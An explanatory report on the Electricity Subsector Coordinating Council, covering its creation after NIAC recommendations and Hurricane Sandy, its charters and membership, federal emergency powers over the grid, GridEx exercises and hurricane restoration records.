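# The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council as a Model of Executive-Level Crisis Coordination

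## What is the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, and why was it created?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) is a voluntary body of power-company chief executives and trade-association heads from the United States and Canada. It represents the electricity industry to the U.S. federal government on emergencies too big for any one company, such as a hurricane that blacks out several states or a coordinated attack on the grid. Its current *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023) makes it the "principal liaison" between the industry and the federal government in preparing for and responding to such events. The council does not regulate its members and cannot give them orders.

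People outside the power industry study the council mainly because of a 2015 finding by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a panel of senior executives and public officials that advises the President. NIAC looked at six industries and concluded that electricity had the best working relationship between chief executives and the federal government. It wanted other industries to build on that relationship because they face the same basic problem. Companies and local bodies run the systems a country depends on, the national government is responsible for national security, and neither can manage a very large disaster alone.

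### The industry, and how it shares crews

American electricity comes from thousands of organizations under three kinds of ownership. Investor-owned utilities are companies with shareholders, and the Edison Electric Institute represents them. Public power utilities belong to cities and other public bodies, and their trade group, the American Public Power Association, serves more than 2,000 of them. Cooperatives belong to their own customers, mostly in rural areas. NIAC's *Executive Collaboration for the Nation's Strategic Critical Infrastructure* (2015) lists the cooperatives' association as having more than 900 members and 42 million consumers, but only about 12 percent of national electricity sales. No single association can speak for all three groups, which is one reason the industry needed a joint body.

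Most of these utilities connect to one another through shared high-voltage lines, so a fault on one company's system can spread to its neighbors. They also compete less than most businesses, because the owner of the wires in a territory usually has a monopoly there. The industry long ago set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write voluntary standards for running the grid. Since 2006, NERC has been a regulator that enforces its standards under federal oversight.

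Utilities also help each other, a practice they call mutual assistance. A company that expects more storm damage than its own crews can repair asks for help, usually through a regional group of utilities. Companies outside the storm's path decide what they can spare and send line workers and bucket trucks. The receiving company directs the work and pays the costs. Sending help is voluntary, but utilities do it because storms are regional and each expects to need help eventually. The agreements behind the practice go back decades. For Hurricane Sandy in 2012, mutual assistance brought in more than 53,000 workers, some from Canada, California and Washington State, according to Multi-Housing News' *Electric Companies Deploy Nationwide Response to Restore Power*.

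The weak point of mutual assistance is getting crews to where they are needed. A utility can lend a convoy of trucks, but it cannot waive the permits that states require or borrow a military cargo plane to carry them.

### The federal partnership

The US government sorts the country's essential systems into sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, among them water, communications, financial services and energy. Electricity has little in common with oil and gas, so the energy sector is divided into a subsector for each, hence the word "subsector" in the council's name. The Department of Homeland Security's *NIPP 2013* (2013), the national plan for protecting these systems, assigns each sector a lead federal department, then called a "sector-specific agency" and now a sector risk management agency. The Department of Energy has this role for the energy sector.

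A sector then has two councils. Its owners and operators form and govern a sector coordinating council, and the government agencies with a stake in the sector form a government coordinating council. The Department of Energy leads the government council for energy. From 2006, a federal framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let the two councils meet in private. Without it, a federal law on advisory committees would have required many of their meetings to be public, which is a problem when members are discussing how a substation could be attacked.

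The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC runs, shares threat information among utilities and between utilities and government. It is separate from the council, but the two work together, according to the American Public Power Association. The center's analysts handle the daily information sharing, while the council's executives deal with policy and crises.

All of this structure except the chief executives was in place before 2012. Electricity already had a sector coordinating council, but NIAC thought none of its members were senior enough.

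### The 2010 recommendation

NIAC had been asking for executive involvement for years, proposing a channel between chief executives and senior intelligence officers in 2006 and calling for a dialogue between chief executives and the White House in 2008. An early executive council for critical infrastructure, formed after the 2008 study, collapsed from "loss of momentum/timing," according to slides from NIAC's *Regional Resilience Working Group* (2013). The slides also list two successes. Executive-level sharing of classified information helped the nuclear industry take only four months to deal with Aurora, a weakness in industrial control systems that engineers discovered in 2006. Kaleidoscope, a Secret Service effort, turned a run of small successes into a fixed protocol.

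The recommendation that had a lasting effect appeared in NIAC's *A Framework for Establishing Critical Infrastructure Resilience Goals* (October 2010). An eighteen-member study group, most of them power-industry executives, held weekly discussions and interviewed utility managers. The group then spent a full day on a paper "stress test" in which staff of the local utility worked through an extreme disaster in the area around Baltimore. In a second day-long session, it presented the results to a roundtable of executives.

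The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC) was impressed with how utilities handled ordinary disruptions but worried about extraordinary ones. Individual companies had robust emergency plans, but the industry had no plan for a major national disaster, and it was unclear who would do what at the national level. Replacements for the largest transformers took 18 to 24 months to manufacture. Useful warnings often stayed classified, and few utility employees had the clearances to read them. NIAC cited a government survey in which 98 percent of private-sector respondents expected federal agencies to provide timely, usable information about cyber threats, but only 27 percent thought they were getting it.

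The first of the report's nine recommendations was that the White House open a dialogue with the chief executives of electricity and nuclear companies about who is responsible for what in a catastrophe. NIAC did not object to the structure of the existing partnership, but thought its participants were not senior enough. They brought technical expertise, but most could not commit other parts of their own companies, let alone influence chief executives elsewhere in the industry. NIAC's *Meeting Minutes for the March 20, 2015 Quarterly Business Meeting* (2015) record that Wallace, the Constellation Energy executive who co-chaired the study, told colleagues that the electricity council then had thirty chief executives, up from none four years earlier.

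The people advising the President to talk to infrastructure executives were largely infrastructure executives themselves. NIAC's members in 2010 included the heads of FedEx Express and BNSF Railway, along with a state governor and New York's police commissioner. Michael Wallace was vice chairman of Constellation, the parent of the Baltimore utility in the stress test. Erle Nye, a former chairman of the Texas power company TXU, signed NIAC's letter to President Obama (2010), which singled out three of the recommendations and put the dialogue first. These executives were well placed to know who in a utility can commit money and crews, but they also had an interest in the access they were recommending.

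The government took almost two years to act. According to the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2016), an ad hoc group of chief executives first met Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano in July 2012. A classified briefing followed in September. Caitlin Durkovich, an assistant secretary at Homeland Security, later described it as eye-opening and said it was the first of a regular series. When Hurricane Sandy arrived at the end of October, the executives had been in direct contact with the two departments for about three months.

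### Sandy

Sandy came ashore in New Jersey on October 29, 2012 and cut power to millions of people. The next afternoon President Obama joined a call from the White House Situation Room with Chu, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and utility executives. According to the White House readout, which a local blog reposted as *Obama Speaks with Electric Utility Executives* (2012), the call was meant to stress that restoring power was a top priority and to find out where federal agencies could do more. Utility Dive reported the following spring that Tom Kuhn, then president of the Edison Electric Institute, also remembered Obama joining a call before the storm hit and saying he would have "no tolerance for red tape."

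The companies knew how to rebuild power lines. Much of what held them up was outside their control:

- **Crew movement.** Trucks coming from other states needed state-specific permits and had to stop at highway weigh stations, as Breaking Energy reported. Tolls slowed them as well, according to a source in The Hill's *Utilities push Obama to nix highway tolls for emergency response*. Crews on the West Coast were simply too far away to drive in quickly.
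- **Fuel.** The affected states ran short of gasoline and diesel.
- **Materials.** One chief executive told NIAC that trucks needed to carry materials were stranded in the wrong place, because nobody had arranged things with other industries beforehand.

Federal help with the first two came within days. The President spoke with utility executives, and on the Thursday after landfall the Defense Department flew bucket trucks and other utility equipment from California to New York. The White House's *Readout of President's Briefing on Response and Recovery Efforts to Hurricane Sandy* also describes an order for the military's supply agency to buy up to 12 million gallons of gasoline and up to 10 million gallons of diesel. A temporary waiver of the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between US ports to American vessels, let more tankers bring fuel to the New York area.

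The government was also receiving requests from all over the storm area, and many of them conflicted. A federal official told NIAC that chief executives on the phone would "cut to the heart" of the issue and say what they needed to restore power. That is plausible, and the airlift is consistent with it. But the White House did all this without a council of chief executives in anything like its present form, and a President can reach the heads of the big utilities by phone during a high-profile disaster. Sandy is good evidence that direct contact with chief executives helps, but weaker evidence that it requires a standing organization.

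The better argument for a permanent arrangement is that an attack could be harder to handle than Sandy was. NIAC's early review of the storm, in April 2013, noted that forecasts had given companies time to move people and equipment into position, and that they would have been less ready for a terrorist or cyber attack of the same force. Wallace later added that nobody can be sure an attack is over, so companies and governments elsewhere may keep the crews and equipment they would normally lend.

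### From the storm to the charter

In January 2013 the ad hoc meetings became a Joint Electric Executive Committee, with a commitment to meet the deputy secretaries of Energy and Homeland Security every quarter. The committee had 23 chief executives, and 16 other senior executives met assistant secretaries every two to four weeks to do the follow-up work. NIAC's April slides already had a page headed "Electricity Sector Success – A Model?"

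On May 8, 2013, the President and senior aides met utility executives at the Department of Energy to review the lessons of Sandy and prepare for the next hurricane season. The White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with Electric Utility CEOs* (2013) lists 36 industry attendees, from the largest investor-owned companies to the municipal utility of Norwich, Connecticut, along with cooperatives, Canadian utilities and federal power agencies. The utilities asked for toll-free passage for repair convoys and for more military flights. The President repeated his wish to treat utility workers as first responders, which would let their trucks cross state lines with fewer stops. The group also discussed a major cyber attack.

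Three months later, on August 5, 2013, the council's steering committee approved the founding *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter*, which made the chief executives the official sector coordinating council. Participation is voluntary under the charter, the council governs itself, and no federal agency regulates it. Its thirty seats cover all three kinds of ownership. The stated objectives include better access to classified information, sharing of security technology, and joint planning with government for events of national significance. NIAC got a seat on the steering committee, which is unusual for a body whose job is to give the President independent advice.

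Three months after the charter, NERC's *Board of Trustees Agenda* (2013) did not yet reflect the change in status and still listed the coordinating council among the reports from NERC's own committees.

The council would probably have been created without Hurricane Sandy, although the May 2013 meeting came after the storm. Chief executives were already meeting cabinet secretaries before Sandy formed, and the charter traces the council's mission to the NIAC recommendation, citing a presidential directive and an executive order on infrastructure security. It does not mention Sandy. Wallace told NIAC in 2015 that the response to Sandy went well because the industry had already spent two years coordinating with the two departments, but by the council's own chronology, the chief executives had been doing so only since July 2012. The storm probably gave busy executives and officials a reason to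 keep taking part after an earlier executive council had lapsed.

### The 2015 verdict

In April 2014 the Obama administration asked NIAC to study the role of chief executives in protecting infrastructure. It wanted to know what would motivate them to take part, what arrangement would work for both sides, and how officials should communicate with them. Four NIAC members formed a working group, with Wallace as chair. They met 25 times, conducted 19 interviews and wrote case studies of six industries: chemicals, communications, electricity, financial services, transportation and water.

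NIAC described the electricity sector as the best current example of chief executives engaging with the federal government, and noted that executives from other industries had started attending the council's meetings. The case study also describes early problems. Participants added agreed actions faster than they finished them, and the list became unmanageable. A large industry exercise in November 2013, which simulated a combined cyber and physical attack on the grid, gave them a shorter list of priorities, but industry and government still struggled to find the staff to follow up.

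The evidence behind the verdict was thin, and NIAC acknowledged that limited time and resources had constrained its data collection. Constance Lau of Hawaiian Electric Industries, who also chaired NIAC, was the only interviewee running a power company at the time. Much of the other evidence on electricity came from unnamed administration officials and published documents, including the council's own brochures. By May 2016 both Lau and Wallace were on the council's roster, Wallace in the NIAC seat. The working group compared how well industries got their leaders to meet with the government and keep coming back, and did not try to measure whether the council had shortened any outage. Its members were knowledgeable about that narrower question, but they were far from being outside evaluators.

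Calling the council a "model" for other sectors also goes further than NIAC's findings support. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017) wrote that NIAC had called it a model for how other sectors could work with government. NIAC did want to extend the approach, but it found in the same report that no single governance model suited every sector. An administration official told the working group that the electricity approach did not work for oil and gas, where most companies are international and antitrust law is a bigger obstacle.

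NIAC responded to that variety by proposing a smaller group, the Strategic Infrastructure Executive Council. The council would bring together senior executives from electricity, water, transportation, communications and financial services with the heads of their counterpart agencies. The electricity industry would sponsor it. A permanent line in the federal budget would pay for staff, because NIAC had seen executive efforts fade when nobody did the work between meetings. Twelve of NIAC's 21 members attended the meeting on March 20, 2015, and they adopted the report without a dissenting vote.

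The government was more hesitant. In August 2015 the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy, responded with five questions based on feedback from federal agencies and other industries' coordinating councils. It asked how the new body would differ from existing ones, who would assign its work, and where industries outside the chosen five would fit in. NIAC replied that December in *Executive Collaboration for the Nation's Strategic Infrastructure* (2015). It proposed that each of the five industries send three to five senior executives, with participation voluntary, and said the partnership's existing rules would need no change. It is unclear whether the White House acted on that reply. The electricity council had already made a modest start of its own by early 2015, with chief executives serving as liaisons to communications, transportation, financial services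 and gas.

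## Who sits on the council, and what does it do when an emergency begins?

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has 27 members, and three trade associations control 24 of the seats. Under the council's May 2023 charter, the Edison Electric Institute appoints twelve chief executives from investor-owned utilities, the American Public Power Association appoints three from public power, and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association appoints three from cooperatives. Electricity Canada, the Canadian industry's association, fills two seats, and the American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and battery companies, fills one.

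The remaining six seats belong to an executive committee, which chooses what the council works on. The committee consists of the heads of the three main associations and the council's three co-chairs, who are utility executives. Each association head picks one co-chair and reviews the choice every two years, so investor-owned, public and cooperative utilities each always have one co-chair.

The full council must meet at least once a year. Members normally get ten business days' notice, but the co-chairs can call a meeting at short notice to prepare for or respond to "an event of national significance," and can hold it online. Between meetings, a joint secretariat of staff from the three associations keeps in touch with the government and with the E-ISAC, the industry's center for sharing threat information.

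The ESCC's April 2026 roster lists members for all 27 seats and seven people in the secretariat. The co-chairs are Bill Fehrman of American Electric Power, Thomas Kent of Nebraska Public Power District and Duane Highley of Tri-State, a cooperative that supplies power to other cooperatives. Most of the biggest investor-owned companies have a seat, including Duke, Southern, Exelon and Pacific Gas & Electric. The public power members include the heads of small municipal utilities in Roseville, California, and Wakefield, Massachusetts.

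Members can serve indefinitely, and eight of the 27 were already on the roster that the ESCC (2019) showed to state energy officials seven years earlier. Fehrman has appeared on the council's lists as the head of three different companies since 2016. This continuity helps in an emergency because the executives and the career officials they deal with are likely to know each other already.

### What changed after 2013

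The founding charter of August 2013 provided for 30 seats. The three main associations controlled 24 of those too, so the difference is in the other seats and in who runs the council.

| Seats | 2013 charter | 2023 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Officers, one from each kind of utility | 3 (chair and two vice chairs) | 3 (co-chairs) |
| Heads of the three main US associations | 3 | 3 |
| Other investor-owned utility executives | 12 | 12 |
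| Other public power executives | 3 | 3 |
| Other cooperative executives | 3 | 3 |
| Canadian industry | 1 | 2 |
| Clean power association | 0 | 1 |
| NERC, grid operators, independent generators, nuclear industry and NIAC | 5 (one each) | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 27 |

In 2013 a nine-seat steering committee set the council's direction. The three main utility associations had three votes, the Canadian association had one, and the other five went to NERC, the regional grid operators, the independent generators, the nuclear industry and NIAC. Changing the charter took two-thirds of the committee, so the utility associations needed votes from other members. Today's executive committee consists of the heads of the three main associations and the co-chairs they choose, and it approves the charter itself. The Department of Energy then affirms that the council reflects the industry.

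The change was partly gradual. The chair and vice chairs were calling themselves co-chairs by 2016, and NIAC was no longer on the steering committee by February 2019. NERC, the grid operators, the independent generators and the nuclear industry still had seats then, so they lost them sometime in the next four years. The current charter lets the council bring in NERC, grid operators and fuel suppliers as nonvoting advisors.

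Neither charter gives a reason. A committee of six is easier to assemble in the middle of the night, and the utilities that own the wires do most of the repair work after a storm. But the council lost some knowledge it might need in a cyber attack. PJM, one of the regional grid operators that balance supply and demand, covers all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. Its chief executive sat on the steering committee in 2019. No American regional grid operator is on the 2026 roster, although Ontario's has one of the Canadian seats. Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, is also absent.

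### What the council cannot do

The council is voluntary and unregulated, and it cannot give its members orders. A chief executive who agrees during a call to send crews or release a spare transformer commits only that executive's company. Members do not have to agree with each other, since the charter encourages them to voice "divergent concerns and perspectives."

The 2023 charter also describes the council as a "non-advocacy" body. That description is harder to accept, because all three associations that staff the council lobby the federal government, and the same charter has the council advise officials on how their policies would affect the industry. This probably makes little difference in the first hours of a blackout, but it matters more in ordinary times, when the same people discuss security rules that would cost utilities money.

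The council's government counterpart is the Energy Sector Government Coordinating Council (EGCC), which an assistant secretary of energy and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency co-chair. It has similar limits. Under the *Energy Sector Government Coordinating Council Charter* (2019), the EGCC takes no votes, and its actions do not bind any agency.

### The power to give orders

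The federal government can compel grid companies to act in some emergencies. In December 2015 Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity. The section allows the Secretary of Energy to issue emergency orders once the President has declared a grid security emergency in writing.

The definition in the U.S. Code is narrow. It covers a cyber attack, an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that can destroy electronics), a geomagnetic storm caused by solar activity, or a direct physical attack. The event must also significantly reduce the reliability of critical parts of the high-voltage grid or of lines serving important military sites. Imminent danger of such an event also meets the definition.

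Hurricanes, ice storms and wildfires do not qualify, and small attacks probably don't either. On Christmas Day 2022, attackers damaged four distribution substations near Tacoma, Washington, and cut power to about 30,000 customers, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure* (2025). That attack probably would not meet the test because the substations were part of the local network.

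Once the President has declared the emergency, the Secretary can, without notice or a hearing, order any emergency measures he or she judges necessary to protect or restore reliability. The orders can apply to NERC, its regional bodies, or any owner, operator or user of critical grid equipment. An order lasts at most fifteen days. The Secretary can renew it for up to fifteen days at a time, but only if the President first confirms in writing, for each renewal, that the emergency continues or the measure is still needed. The President must also promptly notify Congress of the original declaration.

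Before issuing an order, the Secretary must by law consult the council "to the extent practicable," along with the Canadian and Mexican authorities, federal regulators and the companies that could receive the order. The consultation is about how to implement the measures, and the Secretary can skip it if there is no time. Even so, Congress rarely names a private, voluntary group of executives in an emergency statute.

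The Department of Energy was supposed to write its procedures within 180 days. It published them in January 2018, about nineteen months late. The version in the eCFR's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) works like this:

1. The President's written declaration reaches the department.
2. An internal emergency council, which the deputy secretary chairs, holds at least one meeting and assigns officials to gather information.
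3. Officials try to consult the ESCC, the E-ISAC, NERC, affected companies and other governments.
4. The internal council sends its recommendations to the Secretary, who decides whether to issue an order.
5. The department sends the order to the companies by the fastest means available, relying where it can on existing bodies such as the ESCC and the E-ISAC.

The Secretary can depart from any of this. According to Utility Dive, many power companies had asked the department to fit the new authority into their existing partnership with the government, and the department named the council as one of the channels it would use. In a declared emergency, the council would therefore advise on an order before it is issued and then help deliver it.

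Companies could ask the Secretary to clarify or reconsider an order, including because it was technically unworkable. They would have to comply in the meantime unless the Secretary suspended the order, and the department could take enforcement action against those that did not. Utilities would have fairly little to lose by complying. The law protects them from penalties under the Federal Power Act for anything the order forced them to do, unless they were grossly negligent. Federal regulators must also provide a way to recover substantial, prudent costs that companies cannot recover through their normal rates or sales.

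No President appears to have declared a grid security emergency. In August 2026, President Trump declared a different kind of emergency, a national emergency over foreign threats to the grid, under general emergency and economic sanctions laws (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

The Secretary has much more often used section 202(c) of the same act, which dates from 1935. It allows the Secretary to order temporary changes in how companies generate and transmit electricity without a presidential declaration. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026 in which the department used it, 23 of them since the start of 2025. In some, grid operators asked for help during heat waves or storms. In others, the department ordered old power plants to stay open, though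 no grid operator seems to have requested it. In September 2026, a federal appeals court threw out one of these orders, for a coal plant in Michigan.

Neither power seems to let the Secretary make an Ohio utility lend its line crews to Florida after a hurricane. Section 215A does not cover hurricanes, and section 202(c) covers electricity and the equipment that carries it. It is therefore hard to argue that utilities cooperate in storms to avoid being forced to. A cyber attack on several regions at once would be different, because the executives on the call would know that the government could issue orders.

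### Calling the executives together

The ESCC Playbook, the council's emergency plan, sets out what industry and government executives each do in normal times and in a crisis. It also covers the operating organizations that protect the grid and restore power. The council has published summaries of the Playbook but apparently not its full text. The charters, fact sheets and a 2019 diagram are enough to reconstruct most of the emergency sequence, although they come from different years.

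An activation starts when the co-chairs judge an event nationally significant enough to bring members together. The charter sets no threshold, such as a number of customers without power. The government could also start an activation, at least under the 2013 charter, which had the council's secretary arrange conference calls at officials' request.

The co-chairs get more warning of some threats than others. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming days ahead, so the first call can take place before landfall. A cyber attack may first look like an ordinary malfunction at one company, in which case the first warning is likely to come through the E-ISAC.

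When an emergency begins, the co-chairs waive the usual meeting notice and members join by phone or video. The ESCC (2016) lists senior officials from the White House, cabinet departments, federal law enforcement and national security agencies as its government counterparts. The Department of Energy leads for the government. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, is the other usual participant, and the National Security Council can speak for the White House.

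Who else joins depends on the problem, but the EGCC's membership is a good guide. It includes agencies that control things utilities may need in a disaster, such as the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys fuel for the military, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which controls airspace. Other members include the Coast Guard, the Department of Transportation, the FBI, the Canadian embassy, and associations of governors and state regulators. The agencies normally send director-level staff, but in a crisis chief executives expect to talk to someone more senior.

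Until March 2025, the CIPAC framework let industry and government hold these discussions in private.

### What they ask for

The council's 2016 fact sheet gives three reasons for executives and senior officials to coordinate. They can help make the response effective, decide which needs come first, and support "deviation from standard procedures during an incident." The last is the most distinctive, because a utility's storm manager can work well within the rules, but someone has to persuade an agency to suspend them.

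The requests after Hurricane Sandy were for toll and permit waivers for repair convoys, military flights for bucket trucks, and emergency fuel. Large transformers are also hard to move. One can weigh hundreds of tons and may require a special rail car, reinforced roads or a barge. The ESCC reported in June 2017 that it had worked with the government and other industries on a guide to moving such equipment quickly in an emergency.

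During an attack, executives need to know whether the attackers are still active and which equipment they are targeting, and this information may matter more than repair trucks. It may also be classified, and the 2013 charter did not require members to hold a security clearance. Section 215A partly addresses this by having officials give key staff at companies that receive an emergency order temporary access to classified information, as far as they can without endangering secrets. That helps only after a presidential declaration. At other times, the council depends on agencies to declassify warnings or brief the members who have clearances.

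The federal government cannot grant every request. States issue many of the permits for oversized trucks, and the National Council on Electricity Policy's *NCEP Mini Guide* gives state utility commissions, energy offices and emergency managers a large role in gathering resources within their states. A federal official can press a governor to let the trucks through, but the state usually decides.

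### How a request reaches the federal response

Most requests do not need a chief executive. The federal government's general disaster plan divides the work into numbered emergency support functions, and energy is number 12 (ESF-12). The Department of Energy leads ESF-12 and brings together information and resources from other agencies.

In the council's 2019 diagram, ESF-12 calls run alongside the executives' conversations with senior officials. The diagram shows information about the situation, requests for support, and coordination passing between the two sides. A utility that needs fuel for its trucks can presumably raise this on an ESF-12 call, where the department can take it to FEMA or the military. If the request stalls or competes with requests from hospitals and water companies, a chief executive can raise it with a cabinet official.

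The two levels also keep each other informed. Operations staff know which substations have flooded and which crews are waiting at a state line. Executives can tell officials which of these problems is holding up the rest. However, a company whose chief executive has the Energy Secretary's attention could get help before one with a more urgent need. Having public power and cooperative executives on the same call partly guards against this.

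### Crews, equipment and the public message

The three kinds of utilities each have their own mutual assistance programs, and the people who run them match requests with available workers. The council does not decide where individual crews go. For very large disasters, the Edison Electric Institute has a national process that goes beyond the usual regional groups. The public power and cooperative associations coordinate their own members. Program organizers report to the executives on the response's progress and obstacles.

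Some companies have agreed in advance to share transformers, and a service called SpareConnect helps utilities find out who has suitable spare equipment. The council's Cyber Mutual Assistance program helps companies share cybersecurity specialists.

The associations, companies and government also try to give the public the same information, which the council calls "unity of message." The council wants to avoid a utility promising power by Friday while an official on television says it will take two weeks. Its 2017 summary lists aligning messages as one of its three roles during an incident, along with keeping track of the situation and acting as a counterpart for government executives. A shared message also gives companies and officials a chance to agree on a flattering account of a slow response, so the public still needs journalists and state regulators to check it.

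### A temporary team for Covid-19

The pandemic threatened the people who operate power lines rather than the lines themselves. Control rooms rely on a fairly small number of specially trained staff who cannot easily work from home. In early 2020 the council set up a Covid-19 tiger team, its name for a temporary group with a specific job.

More than 300 volunteers joined, according to the council's April 2026 summary. They came from electricity, gas and nuclear companies, the E-ISAC, Canadian utilities, independent power producers and the federal government. Within days they wrote the first version of a guide to keeping the power system running during the pandemic. They published ten versions as conditions changed.

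During the pandemic, the executives held calls with senior government leaders twice a week. Daily Energy Insider's *ESCC crucial link between government, electric power industry during COVID-19 crisis* describes working groups on keeping control centers and power plants staffed, getting workers into quarantined areas, lending crews safely, and finding scarce supplies. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took part, although neither normally works much with power companies.

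The guide is a good example of the council's work outside storm response. The council could quickly draw on people from across the industry and change its advice as it learned more. Other industries adapted the guide, and international partners translated it. It is hard to tell whether the guide prevented any outages, because utilities had strong reasons to protect their operators anyway and the account of its success comes from the council itself.

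Under the 2023 charter, the executive committee can form a team like this only if no more suitable organization can handle the issue. The issue must also meet at least one further test, such as being national in scope or needing chief executives or senior officials. Each team must have clear goals, specific products and an end date.

### Rehearsing an attack

Serious attacks on the grid are rare, so the council has to practice for them by taking part in several government exercises. In June 2017, for instance, two months before Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston, more than 200 people worked through a simulated major hurricane in the Houston area in an exercise called Clear Path V.

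The largest exercise is GridEx, which NERC's E-ISAC runs every two years. For two days, utilities and their partners respond from their own workplaces to a simulated attack. A control team near Washington manages the exercise, and participants receive a series of simulated developments. Executives and senior officials then hold a separate session, called the executive tabletop, to discuss the decisions they would have to make in such a crisis. Thirty-two electricity executives and senior US officials took part in the 2015 tabletop. The council uses these sessions to set the industry's priorities.

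The latest round, GridEx VIII, ran on November 18 and 19, 2025, with the tabletop on November 20. The American Public Power Association reported that more than 370 organizations participated, 48 percent more than in 2023. Michael Ball, who heads the E-ISAC, told SecurityWeek (2025) that participation by small and medium-sized utilities had risen by 70 percent and that more Canadian organizations had joined. Earlier GridEx reports had recommended increasing participation by both groups.

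The 2025 increase mostly made up for an earlier decline, since about 360 organizations took part in 2015 and more than 400 in 2017. The number of people taking part has risen much more, from 4,400 in 2015 to over 6,000 in 2017 and over 15,000 in 2023.

GridEx VIII simulated a coordinated attack by a hostile country. In the scenario, drones attacked a transformer station and a switchyard at a nuclear power station. The scenario also included a sporting event and threats to the military. NERC published lessons from the exercise in March 2026. Three of the recommendations involve the council directly or the relationship between industry and government.

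Drones produced the clearest problem. Walton (2026) reported in *Drone-Attack Simulation Exposed A Grid Vulnerability* that participants had received varying guidance from different agencies about which detection equipment they could legally use. Utilities can watch for drones near important sites, but a NERC spokeswoman said they can deal with one only after it is safely on the ground, which is "often too late." Chief executives can usefully take this issue to senior officials, because industry needs the government to clarify the law or provide protection.

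NERC also wanted military bases and power companies to develop a shared understanding of how much electricity the bases need and what could interrupt it. It recommended better communication between the council and reliability coordinators, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. Reliability coordinators monitor the grid across a wide area in real time and can direct other operators to act. In a large emergency, they would probably know best which parts of the system were about to fail.

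Some of these concerns had come up before. After the 2023 tabletop exercise, NERC recommended finding ways to keep voice and data communications working, preparing for long disruptions to electricity markets, and improving coordination between industry and the federal government. Daily Energy Insider reported that the executives met again in March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, and that some companies had already started work. The planners of GridEx VIII then made backup communications one of the exercise's objectives, according to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization.

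Communication and coordination came up in both of the last two exercises. The 2023 recommendations were mostly about equipment and contact with government, while the 2025 report added a weakness within the industry itself. It is unclear whether this means utilities are slow to fix problems, because NERC writes a new scenario each time, and a harder one can expose new weaknesses even if the old ones have improved. NERC also runs the exercise and writes the public report, and there is no pass mark that would let outsiders compare one round with the next.

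Many of the reliability coordinators in this finding are regional grid operators that lost their place on the council by 2023. NERC's published recommendation does not link the communication problems to that loss, and they might have been just as bad under the old charter. Still, the council could try bringing grid operators into its calls as advisors, which its charter already allows.

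## Has the council made recovery from hurricanes faster?

The council has probably removed some specific delays after hurricanes, such as waits for permission to fly over damaged lines, but the published figures do not show that it has made recovery faster overall. Florida's utilities restored power much faster after Hurricane Irma in 2017 than after Hurricane Wilma in 2005, but they had strengthened the grid in the years between. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria caused the longest blackout in US history. The council held a call with the Energy Secretary eight days after the storm, but the local utility did not ask mainland companies for crews until almost six weeks after it.

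### Storm by storm

At the peak of the outages from Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, more than 8.5 million customers had no power, according to the Department of Energy's *Overview of Response to Hurricane Sandy-Nor'easter and Recommendations for Improvement* (2013). Within two weeks, utilities had restored power to 99 percent of the customers who could receive it. A customer is a billed account, so a family or an office counts once. The 99 percent figure excludes buildings too damaged to reconnect safely, and there can be many of these after the worst storms.

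Most of the later figures come from the industry. Thomas Fanning, then chief executive of Southern Company and a co-chair of the council, gave Congress the figures for Harvey and Irma in *The 2017 Hurricane Season* (2017). The council's count for Michael appears in Work Truck's *Crews Return Home After Hurricane Michael Response*, and the council reported progress on Laura in a release (Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, 2020). The Puerto Rico figures come from federal agencies, chiefly from *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

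| Storm | Customers without power | Workers | Progress of restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy, October 2012 | 8.5 million at the peak | 67,000 on mutual assistance | 99% of those able to receive power within two weeks |
| Harvey, August 2017 | 350,000 at the daily peak | More than 10,000 | 1.4 million restorations, some of them repeats |
| Irma, September 2017 | 7.8 million at the peak | More than 60,000 | 95% within one week |
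| Maria (Puerto Rico), September 2017 | 1.57 million, the whole island | About half from the Army Corps of Engineers and its contractors at the peak | 95% of those able to receive power after 190 days |
| Michael, October 2018 | About 2.7 million in all | More than 35,000 | About 95% after six days |
| Laura, August 2020 | — | Tens of thousands | About 75% after six days |

Recovery seems to have been faster after Irma than after Sandy, but probably not because the industry sent proportionally more workers. Both storms had roughly eight workers for every thousand customers without power at the peak, and the Sandy count covers only mutual assistance workers, so the total for that storm was higher.

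Recovery from Michael was much slower where the storm hit hardest, which the 95 percent figure does not show. Michael came ashore in the Florida Panhandle on October 10 and went on through Georgia, the Carolinas and Virginia. On October 19, three days after the council's announcement, 125,000 customers still had no power, more than 80 percent of them in Florida, according to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency.

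The percentage of power restored also depends on which utilities and customers are counted. On October 23, the Florida Division of Emergency Management (2018) reported that utilities had restored 88 percent of the state's outages. The same day, Gulf Power said it had restored power to more than 95 percent of its customers who could safely receive it, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Power restored to more than 95 percent of customers following Hurricane Michael*. Both figures could be right, since the state's figure covered more utilities and included buildings that the storm had destroyed. The last Florida outages ended almost a month after landfall, according to Insurance Journal's *One Month Later, Power Fully Restored to Florida Residents Hit by Michael* (2018).

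Power restoration was slower after Laura than at the same stage after Michael because in many of the worst-hit places, crews had to rebuild both the high-voltage lines and the local network before anyone could have power. The pandemic also complicated the work. The council held calls with the Energy Department during Laura, as it had in earlier storms, so the difference between 75 and 95 percent probably reflects the damage more than the coordination.

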